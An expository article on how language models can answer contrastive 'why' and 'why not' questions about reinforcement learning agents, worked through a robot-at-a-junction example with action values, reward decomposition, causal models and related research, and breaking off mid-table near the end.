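# Answering "why" and "why not" questions about reinforcement learning agents with language models

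## Reinforcement learning agents and the questions people ask about them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Unlike a program trained to label photographs, the agent isn't given the right answers in advance. Each action brings a reward or a penalty and puts the agent in a new situation, so each choice affects the ones that follow. The technique has been used in video games, robotics, manufacturing and healthcare.

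People who work with reinforcement learning agents ask why an agent did one thing and not another. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, already let users ask "Why didn't you do X?" (Miller, 2018, *Contrastive Explanation*). *Why?* (Mishra, Soni et al., 2021), which presents a visual tool for questioning reinforcement learning agents, cites earlier research reporting that "why?" and "why not?" are the questions people most commonly ask intelligent systems.

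A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, can serve as an explainer that answers such questions in ordinary prose. The explainer is separate from the agent that chose the action, and it relies on the description it is given of the agent and its task. Judging its answers requires knowing what situation the agent faced, and describing that situation requires a little notation.

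### The decision problem

Researchers describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts:

- a set of states s, the situations in which the agent can find itself;
- the actions a open to the agent in each state;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- rewards R(s, a, s′), the number the agent receives for that step, negative if the step costs something;
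- a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with a robot that collects empty cans. Its state is its battery charge, which is either high or low. When the charge is low, the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to recharge. When the charge is high, recharging is not an available action, so the answer to "why didn't it recharge?" can be that it didn't have that option.

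"Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include anything from the past that matters for the future.

The rewards specify what the agent should achieve but not how. In an example from Sutton and Barto, a chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for capturing pieces, because otherwise it may learn to capture pieces and lose. A single move usually earns no reward, so explaining it means tracing its consequences, often over several steps.

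The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, and each step of delay shrinks a reward by the factor γ:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 10 if it comes immediately, 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later. In many tasks, the sum of discounted rewards stops at a terminal state, such as the end of a game, where the episode ends.

A policy, π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The action value Q(s, a) is the return one can expect if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a stated policy. To compute it, take the next reward, add the discounted value of the place where the agent lands, and average over all the places where it might land:

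Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × ( R(s, a, s′) + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) )

The sum is over every possible next state s′, and Q is zero once the episode has ended. For an optimal policy, Q(s′, π(s′)) equals the highest action value in s′, because such a policy always picks an action with the highest value.

### A robot at a junction

Consider a robot that stands at a junction and has to reach a goal. It has three actions.

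| Action | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | With probability 0.9 the robot reaches the goal at once; with probability 0.1 it falls. The episode ends either way. | +10 at the goal, −20 for a fall |
| ROAD | The robot sets off along the road and reaches the goal one step later. | −1 now, +10 at the next step |
| WAIT | The robot stays at the junction and chooses again. | −1 |

With γ = 0.9 the action values follow in a few lines. ROAD brings a cost of 1 now and the goal one step later:

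Q(ROAD) = −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8

ICE settles everything in a single step, so there is nothing to discount:

Q(ICE) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 9 − 2 = 7

WAIT costs 1 and leaves the robot at the junction. Under the optimal policy it then takes ROAD, which is worth 8 and now lies one step in the future:

Q(WAIT) = −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2

ROAD is the best of the three, and the trained robot in this example takes it.

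The value of 6.2 applies only if the robot takes the road after waiting. If it crossed the ice instead, the value would be −1 + 0.9 × 7 = 5.3, and if it waited forever, the value would be −10. The definition of Q therefore needs a stated policy. The value of 7 for crossing the ice is an average. Nine crossings in ten earn 10, which is more than the road ever earns, and one in ten earns −20. Someone who has watched a few successful crossings could therefore reasonably ask why this robot takes the road.

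### Why a trained policy comes without reasons

For three actions one can work out the values on the back of an envelope. For larger tasks developers train a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that turns a description of the state into an action, or into an estimate of Q for every action. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule of Q-learning, a standard method, by which the agent corrects its estimate after each step:

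Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here r is the reward just received, "max" selects the value of the best action a′ in the next state, and α is the learning rate, which sets how much one experience changes the estimate.

If the robot has learned in this way, its estimate for ICE will hover around 7 after enough crossings and falls. The falls have affected that number, but nobody can tell from the number alone, because a path that always gave a reward of 7 would produce the same estimate. If the network outputs only the chosen action, users cannot see even the estimate. The weights are no easier to interpret, and Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking as an Oracle*, give this as the reason users often cannot tell why an agent made a particular choice.

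Saulières reviews more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents and sorts them by whether they try to explain the whole policy, a sequence of steps, or a single action. One common technique, feature attribution, measures how strongly each input influenced the output. At the junction, it might show that an ice sensor's reading mattered most. But Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that such a result does not clarify how the action serves the agent's long-term objective. The sensor may have mattered because ice is dangerous or because it is fast to travel on, and the attribution alone does not show which.

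### The alternative behind the question

The question "Why did the robot take the road?" leaves out what the robot might have done instead. One of the main findings of Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which applies philosophy and psychology to AI, is that people ask why P happened rather than Q, often without stating Q. Philosophers call P the fact and Q the foil, and a question of this form is a contrastive question. When the question is about an agent, the foil is the action the questioner has in mind that the agent did not take.

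Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The person asking may want to know why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why she opened it rather than letting Michael do it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, since the heat would have been a reason to do that too.

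In his 1990 paper *Contrastive Explanation*, the philosopher Peter Lipton starts from the view that we explain things by giving their causes. Any event has many causes, and the contrast in the question determines which to cite. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year and not in other years, but it does not explain why famine struck India and not another country that had the same drought. The Indian government's failure to store food may explain that. Lipton's rule for a good answer, which Miller adopts, is to cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case of the foil, the alternative in the question.

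Not everyone accepts that contrast matters this much. Miller reports Temple's objection that "why P rather than Q?" only asks why P happened and Q did not, which is an ordinary question about a slightly longer fact. Lipton replied that a full answer to Temple's version would have to explain both halves completely. For a barn fire, that would include the oxygen in the air and the reasons other barns do not burn, which is more than anyone asking about the fire wants to hear. Van Bouwel and Weber object that some why-questions have no foil and come from plain curiosity. This seems a minor worry for an agent with a short list of actions, because the actions it did not take are easy to list and a curious person loses little if the answer mentions one of them.

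At the junction, which reasons answer a "why" question depends on the alternative it names. If the question is "why ROAD, not ICE?", saying that the road leads to the goal doesn't answer it, because the ice can lead there too. The robot takes the road because the risk of a fall on the ice outweighs the cost and delay of the detour. Compared with a certain and immediate reward of 10, the ice loses 3 on average, because one time in ten the robot ends up 30 worse off. The road loses only 2, 1 for its cost and 1 because the robot reaches the goal a step later.

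The ice is irrelevant to the question "why ROAD, not WAIT?" A robot that waits and then takes the road never touches the ice, so "because the ice is slippery" is true but doesn't answer the question. The immediate penalty doesn't explain the choice either, since it is 1 for both actions. ROAD is better because it makes progress, taking the robot to a state worth 10, whereas WAIT leaves it in one worth 8. Discounted by one step, that difference of 2 becomes the 1.8 by which ROAD beats WAIT.

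An MDP also removes a difficulty that concerned Lipton. Asking what made the difference between an event and its absence requires asking how the past would have looked if the event had not occurred, and such questions rarely have a definite answer. With an MDP, one can instead ask what would happen after a given action. If the robot takes ICE at the junction, the transition probabilities give the probability of each next state.

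People also ask why an agent acted differently on two occasions, such as why a robot took the road today when it crossed the ice yesterday. Miller calls such questions bi-factual. If the policy always picks the same action in the same state, then either the state was different or somebody changed the policy in between.

### Guessing which alternative the questioner means

In *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’* (2026), Besch and Gerstenberg tested how people fill in the alternative that a "why" question leaves unstated. They wrote five short scenarios, each in three versions, and recruited 200 participants online. In one scenario, Sally opens a window, and the versions vary who wants cooler air and whether the air conditioning would work better. Somebody then asks, "Why did Sally open the window?" One group of participants chose what the questioner meant: why Sally and not Frank, why she opened the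 window instead of leaving it shut, or why she didn't use the air conditioning instead.

Three other groups never saw the question. One judged what could happen next, without knowing what Sally did. Another judged which alternative was closest to what she did. The third knew what she did and judged what could have happened instead.

This last judgement, expectation in hindsight, matched the chosen alternatives best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectation. Hindsight alone accounted for 67% of the variation in people's choices, while each of the other measures accounted for less than 40%. Prior expectations may still play a part, because the measures overlap (hindsight and prior expectation correlate at 0.86). Participants also chose from three supplied alternatives in a written task, so they had no tone of voice to guide them.

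Applied to the junction, the finding suggests that the questioner is thinking of whichever alternative looks possible after the robot has set off down the road. With the goal visible across the ice, that alternative is probably ICE. If the robot has stood still at every junction so far, it may well be WAIT.

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models, collecting 50 answers per version of each scenario. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice matched that of the human participants in 12 of the 15 cases. GPT-5.2 matched in 10, Mistral-7B in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B in 5, the number expected from random guessing among three options. The models' own hindsight judgements did not reliably predict which alternative they chose. All four are older models, and newer ones may do better. Still, it takes almost no effort to follow the two researchers' suggestion and have the person state the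 alternative. Where that is awkward, the explainer can at least name the alternative it has assumed, so that the person can object.

### What a language model adds and what it risks

Earlier systems mostly took questions in fixed forms and answered from templates. With a language model, users can ask questions in their own words. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4.1 to a set of tools for analyzing an agent that controls the water levels in four linked tanks. The language model read the user's question, selected a tool and wrote up the result. It matched questions to tools with 96.7% accuracy, but this figure doesn't measure whether the explanations were correct.

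Users of this system can ask why the agent did not take some other action at a certain moment. They can also describe the alternative loosely, for instance as more "conservative" behaviour. The agent has no setting for this, so the language model translates the word into a number between 0 and 1. At each step the pump voltages move that fraction of the way towards the agent's original choice, and a simulation shows what would have happened to the water. For "aggressive" behaviour the number is greater than 1. This improves on menus of single actions, though the number is a guess at what the user meant.

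Language models can also give fluent but false reasons for what an agent does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists among the limitations of current systems that they often give plausible but wrong answers. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that shows one way this happens. Two agents search a building after a disaster, an engineer who clears rubble and a medic who treats victims. One policy prioritizes rescue and another prioritizes exploration, but in some states both lead to the same next step. The researchers gave GPT-4 samples of the agent's states and actions and asked it to explain these shared steps. When the agents were following the exploration policy, GPT-4 identified the strategy correctly in none of 20 cases, because it assumed from the disaster setting that they were there to rescue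 people. In a follow-up study, 29 participants could not reliably identify false statements in the explanations they read.

It is easy to make the same mistake at the junction. "The robot took the road because it avoids danger" sounds right, and it is close to the truth when the chance of a fall is one in ten. If the chance were one in a hundred, the sentence would sound just as good, but ICE would then be worth 9.7, and a robot that still took the road would be either making a mistake or following a policy trained for other conditions.

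As Gross and Spieker describe it, the policy makes its decision first, and then someone prompts the language model with a description of the environment, the state and the question. The answer can draw on the agent's internals only if someone includes them in the prompt. Any reasoning the language model writes out before answering is its own reasoning about the robot, so an answer that begins "I took the road because" is wrong to use "I". The explainer can therefore be correct about the task, stating only risks and rewards that are true of the MDP, without being faithful to the agent, which would require giving what in fact determined its choice.

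## Working out the correct answer before asking the model

Marking an explainer's answer right or wrong requires a reference answer computed from the MDP or from the agent itself, preferably before the language model writes anything. A fluent paragraph on why the road was the sensible choice makes it easy to overlook that the ice has the higher computed value.

### What an answer can be true of

Suppose the explainer writes that the robot took the road because the ice was too risky. The sentence can be true or false of three different things:

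- the task: if the robot acts optimally from here on, the road brings the higher expected return, and the risk of a fall is the reason;
- the agent's future behaviour: given what this robot will actually do after setting off, it can expect more from the road than from the ice;
- the cause of the choice: the risk of a fall is what led this robot to take the road.

If a robot has learned accurate action values, picks the action with the highest value and then acts optimally, the sentence is true in all three respects. Small changes at the junction are enough to make it true in some respects and false in others. Much of the research literature doesn't specify which of the three it is about. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) repeats a warning from Freiesleben and König that researchers routinely propose explanation methods without defining what the methods should explain.

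With a discount factor of 0.7 instead of 0.9, the reward at the end of the road loses more of its worth:

Q(ROAD) = −1 + 0.7 × 10 = 6

ICE ends the episode in a single step and keeps its value of 7, so an optimal robot now crosses the ice. The two actions tie at a discount factor of 0.8. Someone who knows every reward and probability but not the discount factor therefore can't work out which action is better, let alone why. Ignoring discounting amounts to setting the discount factor to 1. At the original junction, this gives the right action but a margin of 2 instead of 1.

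Now put the discount factor back to 0.9, and let the robot always make one needless stop on the road, at a cost of another 1. Under its own policy the road is worth

Q(ROAD) = −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2

This equals the value of WAIT under optimal play, because either way the robot wastes one step and loses 1. ICE is still worth 7, so this robot would do better on the ice. The road remains the better action in the task itself, because a robot that drove straight on would get 8. This robot may take the road anyway, for instance if an engineer added the stop after training and the network's estimate for ROAD is still 8. The value of 8 is the right one for understanding the task, but anyone deciding whether to send this robot out needs 6.2.

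A third robot never steps on ice. It takes the road, drives straight on and earns 8, like the optimal robot, so the same statements about the task and future behaviour are true of both. But this robot hasn't weighed the risk against the detour. It would take the road even if only one crossing in a thousand ended in a fall, or if falls carried no penalty, so "the risk outweighed the detour" is a false explanation of its choice. Watching it at this junction won't reveal the difference, but changing how risky the ice is and watching again may.

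| Robot | Discount factor | ROAD | ICE | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.9 | 8 | 7 | Takes the road |
| Optimal | 0.7 | 6 | 7 | Crosses the ice |
| Stops once on the road | 0.9 | 6.2 (8 without the stop) | 7 | Takes the road |
| Never steps on ice | 0.9 | 8 | 7 | Takes the road, whatever the values |

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes two agents that make the same choices for different reasons. Each drives a car and navigates by road signs that show the direction and distance of the destination. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of ten miles. Agent A uses only the direction. Agent B turns right if it sees either the direction or the ten-mile distance. Both always turn right when they see the whole sign and turn at random when they see none of it.

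Beechey and colleagues divide the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages how much each input changes the outcome over every order in which the inputs could become known. The sign raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1. For agent A, the direction gets all of that 0.5 increase, while for agent B, direction and distance get 0.25 each. "It turned right because the sign pointed right" is therefore a complete explanation for A but accounts for only half of the increase for B. Calculating these figures requires observing or assuming how each agent would act with part of the sign hidden. Turning left would also have led to the destination, by a route of the same length. The sign therefore determined which way the car turned without affecting how far it drove, and "it turned right because that way was shorter" is false for both agents.

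Whether action values helped cause a choice depends on how the agent works. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) distinguishes agents that use value estimates in the policy itself from agents that use them only for learning. DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, is the first kind. It compares its estimates and takes the action with the highest one. PPO, another common training method, uses value estimates to train a separate network, and that network picks the action. If a PPO robot takes the road, "it expected 8 from the road and 7 from the ice" may be correct about the task, but the robot didn't compare those values at the junction.

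Some questions are about a habit rather than a single choice. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service whose agent plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of requests. The song is an acceptable pick each time, and only the frequency is odd. They propose expressing a habit as a number computed from the policy, such as the probability of that song averaged over a fixed set of requests, and then asking why the number is high. "Why does the robot always stop on the road?" is also a question about a habit, and comparing ROAD with ICE does not answer it.

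### Computing what a fixed policy will do

The figure of 6.2 for the robot that stops came from adding up three rewards by hand. The general method starts from the fact that a fixed policy leaves nothing to choose. In each state s the agent takes the action π(s), so the MDP reduces to a Markov chain, which consists of states and the probabilities of moving between them:

P_π(s′ | s) = P(s′ | s, π(s))

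*COOL-MC* (2026), which applies a verification tool of that name to the maintenance of bridges, describes this chain as a full account of a policy's observable behaviour: the states it visits, the transitions it takes and the probability of every outcome. The value of a state in the chain is the expected return from there on,

V(s) = Σ P_π(s′ | s) × ( R(s, π(s), s′) + γ V(s′) )

which gives one equation for each state and so as many equations as unknowns. For the robot that stops, one can solve them backwards from the goal:

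- on the road after the stop: V = 10
- on the road before the stop: V = −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8
- at the junction: V = −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2

The road has to count as two states here. If it were only one, a robot whose policy is to stop on the road would stop at every step and never arrive.

The equations also cope with loops. Take a robot that tosses a coin at the junction and either sets off down the road or waits and tosses again. Its transition probabilities are the averages of those for the two actions, and the value of the junction appears on both sides:

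V = 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 V)

The solution is V = 3.5 / 0.55, or about 6.36. Simulating thousands of coin tosses would give an approximation of the same number.

The chain is not quite enough for a contrastive question, because it contains only the actions that the agent takes. The robot that stops never goes onto the ice, so ICE does not occur in its chain. The answer also needs the action value of ICE under the robot's own policy, which is still 7 because the episode ends there. The action value of WAIT is −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 4.58, because the robot waits and then takes the road with its stop.

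For larger tasks, programs can build and solve the chain. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) tests policies in which a language model acts as the agent. The tool starts at the initial state, gets an action from the policy, adds only the states to which that action can lead, and repeats this for each new state. It then passes the finished chain to Storm, a model checker, which computes exact probabilities, such as the probability that a taxi eventually runs out of fuel. Building only the reachable part saves a great deal of computation, but a "why not" question also requires the states that only the alternative action leads to. The method needs a complete description of the environment and becomes impractical when there are too many states and transitions.

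The same programs can also solve the MDP without fixing a policy, to find the best result any policy could achieve. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) does both for a model of intensive care and notes that analyzing the full MDP gives theoretical bounds but does not describe how a specific trained policy behaves. At the junction, the bound is 8, and the robot that stops falls 1.8 short. Gross and Spieker use exact solutions of this kind to grade language models' explanations.

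None of this identifies the cause of the choice, because the optimal robot and the robot that never steps on ice have the same chain from this junction onwards. Every number computed from that chain is therefore the same for both.

### Comparing what would happen

A difference of 1 between two action values shows which action is better, but a user may want to know what the robot would have encountered on the ice. According to Saulières, most methods that explain an action by its expected outcomes describe future states (16 works) rather than rewards (10 works).

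van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, worked out an early method of this type. Their example is an agent that crosses a grid with traps, a monster and a forest, and a user who asks why it went up and then right and not the other way round. The method first turns the question into an alternative policy by adding a bonus to the agent's action values:

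Q_alt(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Q_bonus(s, a)

The bonus favours the actions named in the question and fades with distance from the state where the question arose, so the agent gradually returns to its usual behaviour. A known or learned model of the environment then simulates the agent's own policy and this alternative for a number of steps. Classifiers translate the simulated states and actions into terms such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster". The explanation lists the consequences that occur only under the agent's policy, and a longer version adds those that occur only under the alternative.

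At the junction, a bonus of slightly more than 1 makes ICE the robot's first choice, and the simulation can begin. WAIT needs a bonus of more than 1.8. But waiting leaves the robot at the junction, where the bonus still applies, so it waits again at every step of the simulation. Whoever writes the reference answer has to decide whether "why didn't it wait?" means waiting once, which is worth 6.2, or waiting forever, which is worth −10.

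A more serious problem is how the method handles chance. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest following the most probable transition at every step to get a single story for each policy. On the ice, that transition leads to the goal, so the fall, which has a probability of 0.1, never appears in the story. The comparison then shows that both actions reach the goal and that ROAD involves a road, which implies that the robot should have crossed the ice. The paper mentions that one could build a Markov chain instead of a single path. The junction needs this version because it includes the probability of a fall, which is 0.1 for ICE and 0 for ROAD.

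Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, make the same criticism and offer a remedy. For each future step they estimate the expected outcome, averaged over everything that might happen. With rewards as the outcome, the action value becomes a timetable:

Q(s, a) = Σ γ^h × (expected reward h steps from now)

The timetable for ROAD is −1 now and +10 at the next step, and for ICE it is 7 now and nothing later. Choosing ROAD therefore means giving up 8 now for 10 one step later, which is worth 9 after discounting. The outcome can also be an event, such as a fall, and the timetable then lists probabilities. Ruggeri and colleagues learn these numbers from the agent's experience, which requires no model of the environment but gives estimates that may be wrong. When the MDP is known, computing the numbers from the chain is safer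 for a reference answer.

Both methods describe the agent's future behaviour by predicting what follows if it keeps to its trained policy. For the alternative, Ruggeri and colleagues change only the first action and then return to the trained policy, whereas the bonus used by van der Waa and colleagues can change several actions before it fades. If the trained policy is not optimal, the results of either method may be wrong about the task. Neither method shows that the consequences it lists helped cause the agent's choice.

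van der Waa and colleagues also showed sample explanations to 82 people in a pilot survey and asked which helped them most. Participants preferred explanations of the whole strategy to explanations of a single action, and more information to less. As the researchers note, the grid was so simple that the best next action was mostly obvious, which may have made explanations of single actions seem trivial. The survey measured preference, and people can prefer an explanation that is wrong.

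### Splitting the value by type of reward

Rewards often come in recognizable types. At the junction there are three: the goal, falls and travel. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the types apart throughout, so that each has an action value of its own and these add up to the usual one:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the reward types c

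To explain why an agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂, they subtract type by type:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive Δ_c is a reason for a₁ and a negative one is a reason against it. For the original junction with a discount factor of 0.9, the calculation looks like this:

| | Goal | Fall | Travel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAD | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 | −1 | 8 |
| ICE | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.1 × (−20) = −2 | 0 | 7 |
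| ROAD minus ICE | 0 | +2 | −1 | +1 |

With three types a user can take in the whole table. The video game Dota 2, which Juozapaitis and colleagues cite, has more than ten. They therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the reasons that decide the matter. Let d be the sum of all the disadvantages of a₁, taken as positive numbers. The positive part of the explanation is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh d:

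MSX⁺ = the smallest set M of reward types for which Σ Δ_c > d, summed over the types in M

For ROAD against ICE, d is 1, the travel cost. The fall contributes 2, so it is a sufficient reason on its own. The negative part, MSX⁻, is the smallest set of disadvantages that makes every reason in MSX⁺ necessary. To find it, one removes the weakest reason from MSX⁺ and looks for disadvantages that outweigh the rest. Here, removing the fall leaves 0, which the travel cost of 1 outweighs. The reference answer is therefore that the road adds a travel cost of 1 but avoids an average loss of 2 from falling.

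At a discount factor of 0.7, the preference reverses. ICE then has an advantage of 2 on the goal and 1 on travel, and a disadvantage of 2 on falls. The goal advantage alone only equals the disadvantage, so MSX⁺ has to contain both the goal and travel, and "it crossed the ice to reach the goal sooner" would not be a sufficient answer.

ROAD against WAIT has no disadvantages at all. The robot that waits reaches the goal one step later and pays for one more step, which makes 0.9 for the goal and 0.9 for travel in favour of ROAD. In such cases Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty, as a sign that one action is better in every respect. (The strict inequality in the formula would still pick out one reason, so a program has to treat this case separately.)

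The goal column shows zero because two differences between the actions cancel out. The road is certain to reach the goal, which is worth 1 more on average than a nine-in-ten chance, but it gets there a step later, which lowers its value by 1. These effects cancel only because the discount factor and the chance of a safe crossing both happen to be 0.9. An explainer that mentions either the delay or the road's greater certainty is correct, but a grader who relied on the table alone might mark it wrong. The timetable of Ruggeri and colleagues shows the delay, and they demonstrate that one can split an action value by reward type and time step at once.

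### The points at which the answer flips

A reason is easier to check if one knows how much it would have to change before the other action won. Let p be the probability of a fall. Then ICE is worth

10 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 10 − 30p

and this exceeds the road's 8 if p is below 1/15, or about 6.7%. Now keep p at 0.1 and let the penalty for a fall be F. ICE is worth 9 − 0.1F, which exceeds 8 if F is below 10. In the same way, ICE wins if the travel cost c rises above 2 or, as before, if the discount factor drops below 0.8. All four results follow from one condition. ICE is the better action whenever

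p × (10 + F) < c + 10 × (1 − γ)

The left side is the average loss on the ice, and the right side is the loss on the road. At the original junction, these were 3 and 2, respectively.

Each flip point holds only while everything else stays the same. With a fall probability of 0.08 and a penalty of 14, neither number has passed its own flip point, yet ICE is the better choice because it is worth 10 − 0.08 × 24 = 8.08.

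Flip points make vague claims specific enough to grade. "The robot would have crossed if only one attempt in twenty ended in a fall" is correct about the task, since 5% is below the threshold. The same sentence with "one in twelve" is false, because ICE would then be worth 7.5. These results may not hold for a particular trained robot. The one that never steps on ice has no flip point, and the one that stops on the road is already on the wrong side of it. Even a robot that learned its values correctly at p = 0.1 may not change its behaviour when somebody salts the ice, unless it can observe the difference and has learned what it means.

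### When the agent's own numbers mislead

Juozapaitis and colleagues meant their method mainly for values that the agent itself has learned, and they found that some learning methods produce values that are useless for explanation. One, called HRA, learns the value of each reward type separately, as if the agent would later pursue that type alone. Applied to WAIT at the junction, it gives 8.1 for the goal, 0 for falls and −1 for travel, a total of 7.1, when the correct value is 6.2. The fall estimate is based on the robot taking the road after waiting, where it can't fall, and the travel estimate is based on it crossing the ice, where travel is free, but the robot can't do both. With these numbers, WAIT would even score higher than ICE.

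Another method, drSARSA, learns consistent values, but for the policy the agent followed during training, when it sometimes took random actions to explore. Users normally run the agent without exploration, so the explanation describes a worse policy than the one they see. Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend a third method, drQ, which chooses the next action by its total value across all types, then uses that same action to update the value for every type. They prove that, for tasks small enough to store in a table, drQ converges to the correct values of the optimal policy for each type.

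They tested neural-network versions of all three in CliffWorld, a grid with cliffs, gold, treasure and a monster. The grid is small enough to compute the correct value of each reward type for whatever policy an agent has learned. The drQ and drSARSA estimates ended up almost exactly right, while the HRA estimates stayed far off. In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent walked into a wall and stayed there until the episode ended. Its decomposed values showed that it did this because it expected to collect gold as well if it didn't take the treasure yet.

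Lunar Lander, a simulated rocket landing, gave a less obvious result. Its designers had added shaping rewards, small extra rewards that guide learning, for things such as low speed and closeness to the landing pad. In a typical state near the pad, the minimal sufficient explanation for firing the main engine consisted of speed and distance to the pad, and the penalty for crashing hardly mattered. The explanation "It fired the engine to avoid a crash" would therefore misdescribe the numbers the agent acted on, even though most people would find it obviously right.

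Reward decomposition needs rewards that split into meaningful types, and an agent that learns a value for each type needs access to the separate rewards during training. What the values describe depends on how they are obtained. Values computed from the MDP under optimal play are correct about the task, while values computed from the policy's Markov chain describe the agent's future behaviour. If the agent acts by picking the highest total, values read from the agent itself come closest to the cause of its choice because it compared those numbers, though they don't explain why the network arrived at them.

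### Tracing causes through the environment

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a hand-drawn causal graph to answer "why" and "why not" questions. Each arrow in the graph runs from one variable to another and belongs to an action. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for instance, building a supply depot affects the number of depots, which in turn influences how many enemy units and buildings the player destroys. While the agent trains, the system uses the agent's recorded experience to fit an equation for each arrow, which estimates how strongly the action changes the variable the arrow points to.

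The system answers a "why" question by following the arrows from the action to the rewards. To keep the answer short, Madumal and colleagues include only the action's immediate effect, the variables just before the reward, and the reward itself. For a "why not" question, the system also traces the chain from the alternative action and reports where the two chains differ. When asked why the agent did not build barracks, it replies that building a supply depot was more desirable because it leads to more depots, with the aim of destroying more units and buildings.

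That reply gives a difference, as Lipton's rule requires, but the calculation doesn't compare the returns of the two actions. "More desirable" rests on the assumption that the agent chose well. At the junction, a causal graph would show that ICE can lead to the goal or to a fall and that ROAD leads to the goal. It would show the same at a discount factor of 0.7, where the road is the wrong choice. The method therefore shows how the environment works but not which action is better. To see how well the equations fit the agent, Madumal and colleagues used them to predict its next action. The predictions were right up to 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, at most 72.1% in Lunar Lander, and about 57% in a walking task with continuous movements, which the method can't represent properly.

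In their user study, 120 people in four equal groups watched clips of an agent playing StarCraft II. Three groups could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action. One got answers from the causal model, one from a more detailed version of it, and one from an older method that names only the variable an action is likely to increase. The fourth group got no explanations. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next, scoring 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

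| Explanations | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal model | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal model | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Participants who saw the causal model's explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw no explanations (p = 0.006) and those who saw the older method's (p = 0.034). The detailed version did not differ significantly from any other group. The scores are still modest, since anyone who answers "I don't know" eight times gets 8. Participants rated the causal explanations as more complete and satisfying than those of the older method, but none of the differences in trust were significant. The study offers good evidence that causal explanations help people anticipate what an agent will do, but it did not test whether the reasons given were the agent's own.

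The main practical obstacle is that the graph has to be drawn by hand. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) learn it from data instead. They draw an arrow from one variable to another if the first still helps to predict the second once all other inputs are known. Their method also handles continuous actions. It explains an action by simulating the most likely course of events, so at the junction its explanation would leave out the fall, as would the single-path version of van der Waa and colleagues' method.

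### Finding the inputs behind a choice

All these methods work with consequences or rewards, while *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2025) looks at the inputs, for agents that choose their actions from images. VisionMask is a second network that produces a map of the image for each available action, scoring how much each pixel supports that action. Zuo and colleagues train it using the agent's responses, leaving the agent itself unchanged. The pixels marked for the chosen action should be enough to make the agent choose it again, the pixels marked for other actions should make the agent less likely to choose it, and the unmarked pixels should not favor any action.

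In six games and driving simulations, the agent picked the same action from the marked pixels alone in 87.8% to 99.6% of cases. This is direct evidence about which inputs caused the choice. The method doesn't require the rewards or the transition probabilities, but it does need access to the agent's network during training. In the accompanying survey, 63 people saw nine examples and over 89% found the maps helpful, but this is weaker evidence because nobody tested whether they understood the agent better.

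Like other forms of feature attribution, VisionMask shows which inputs mattered but not why. A map that marks the ice would be equally accurate for the robot that weighs the chance of a fall against the length of the detour and for the robot that never steps on ice.

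## Describing the decision problem in the prompt

To reach the reference answer, the explainer needs the facts that answer is based on. If the prompt leaves one out, the explainer has to guess or rely on what it learned in training, and a wrong guess can read as well as a correct statement.

### What to include

For the question "why ROAD, not ICE?", the prompt must include every number used to calculate the two action values. One can work out the effect of leaving a number out for the junction.

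| Missing fact | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| Probability of a fall | ICE could be worth anything between −20 and 10. |
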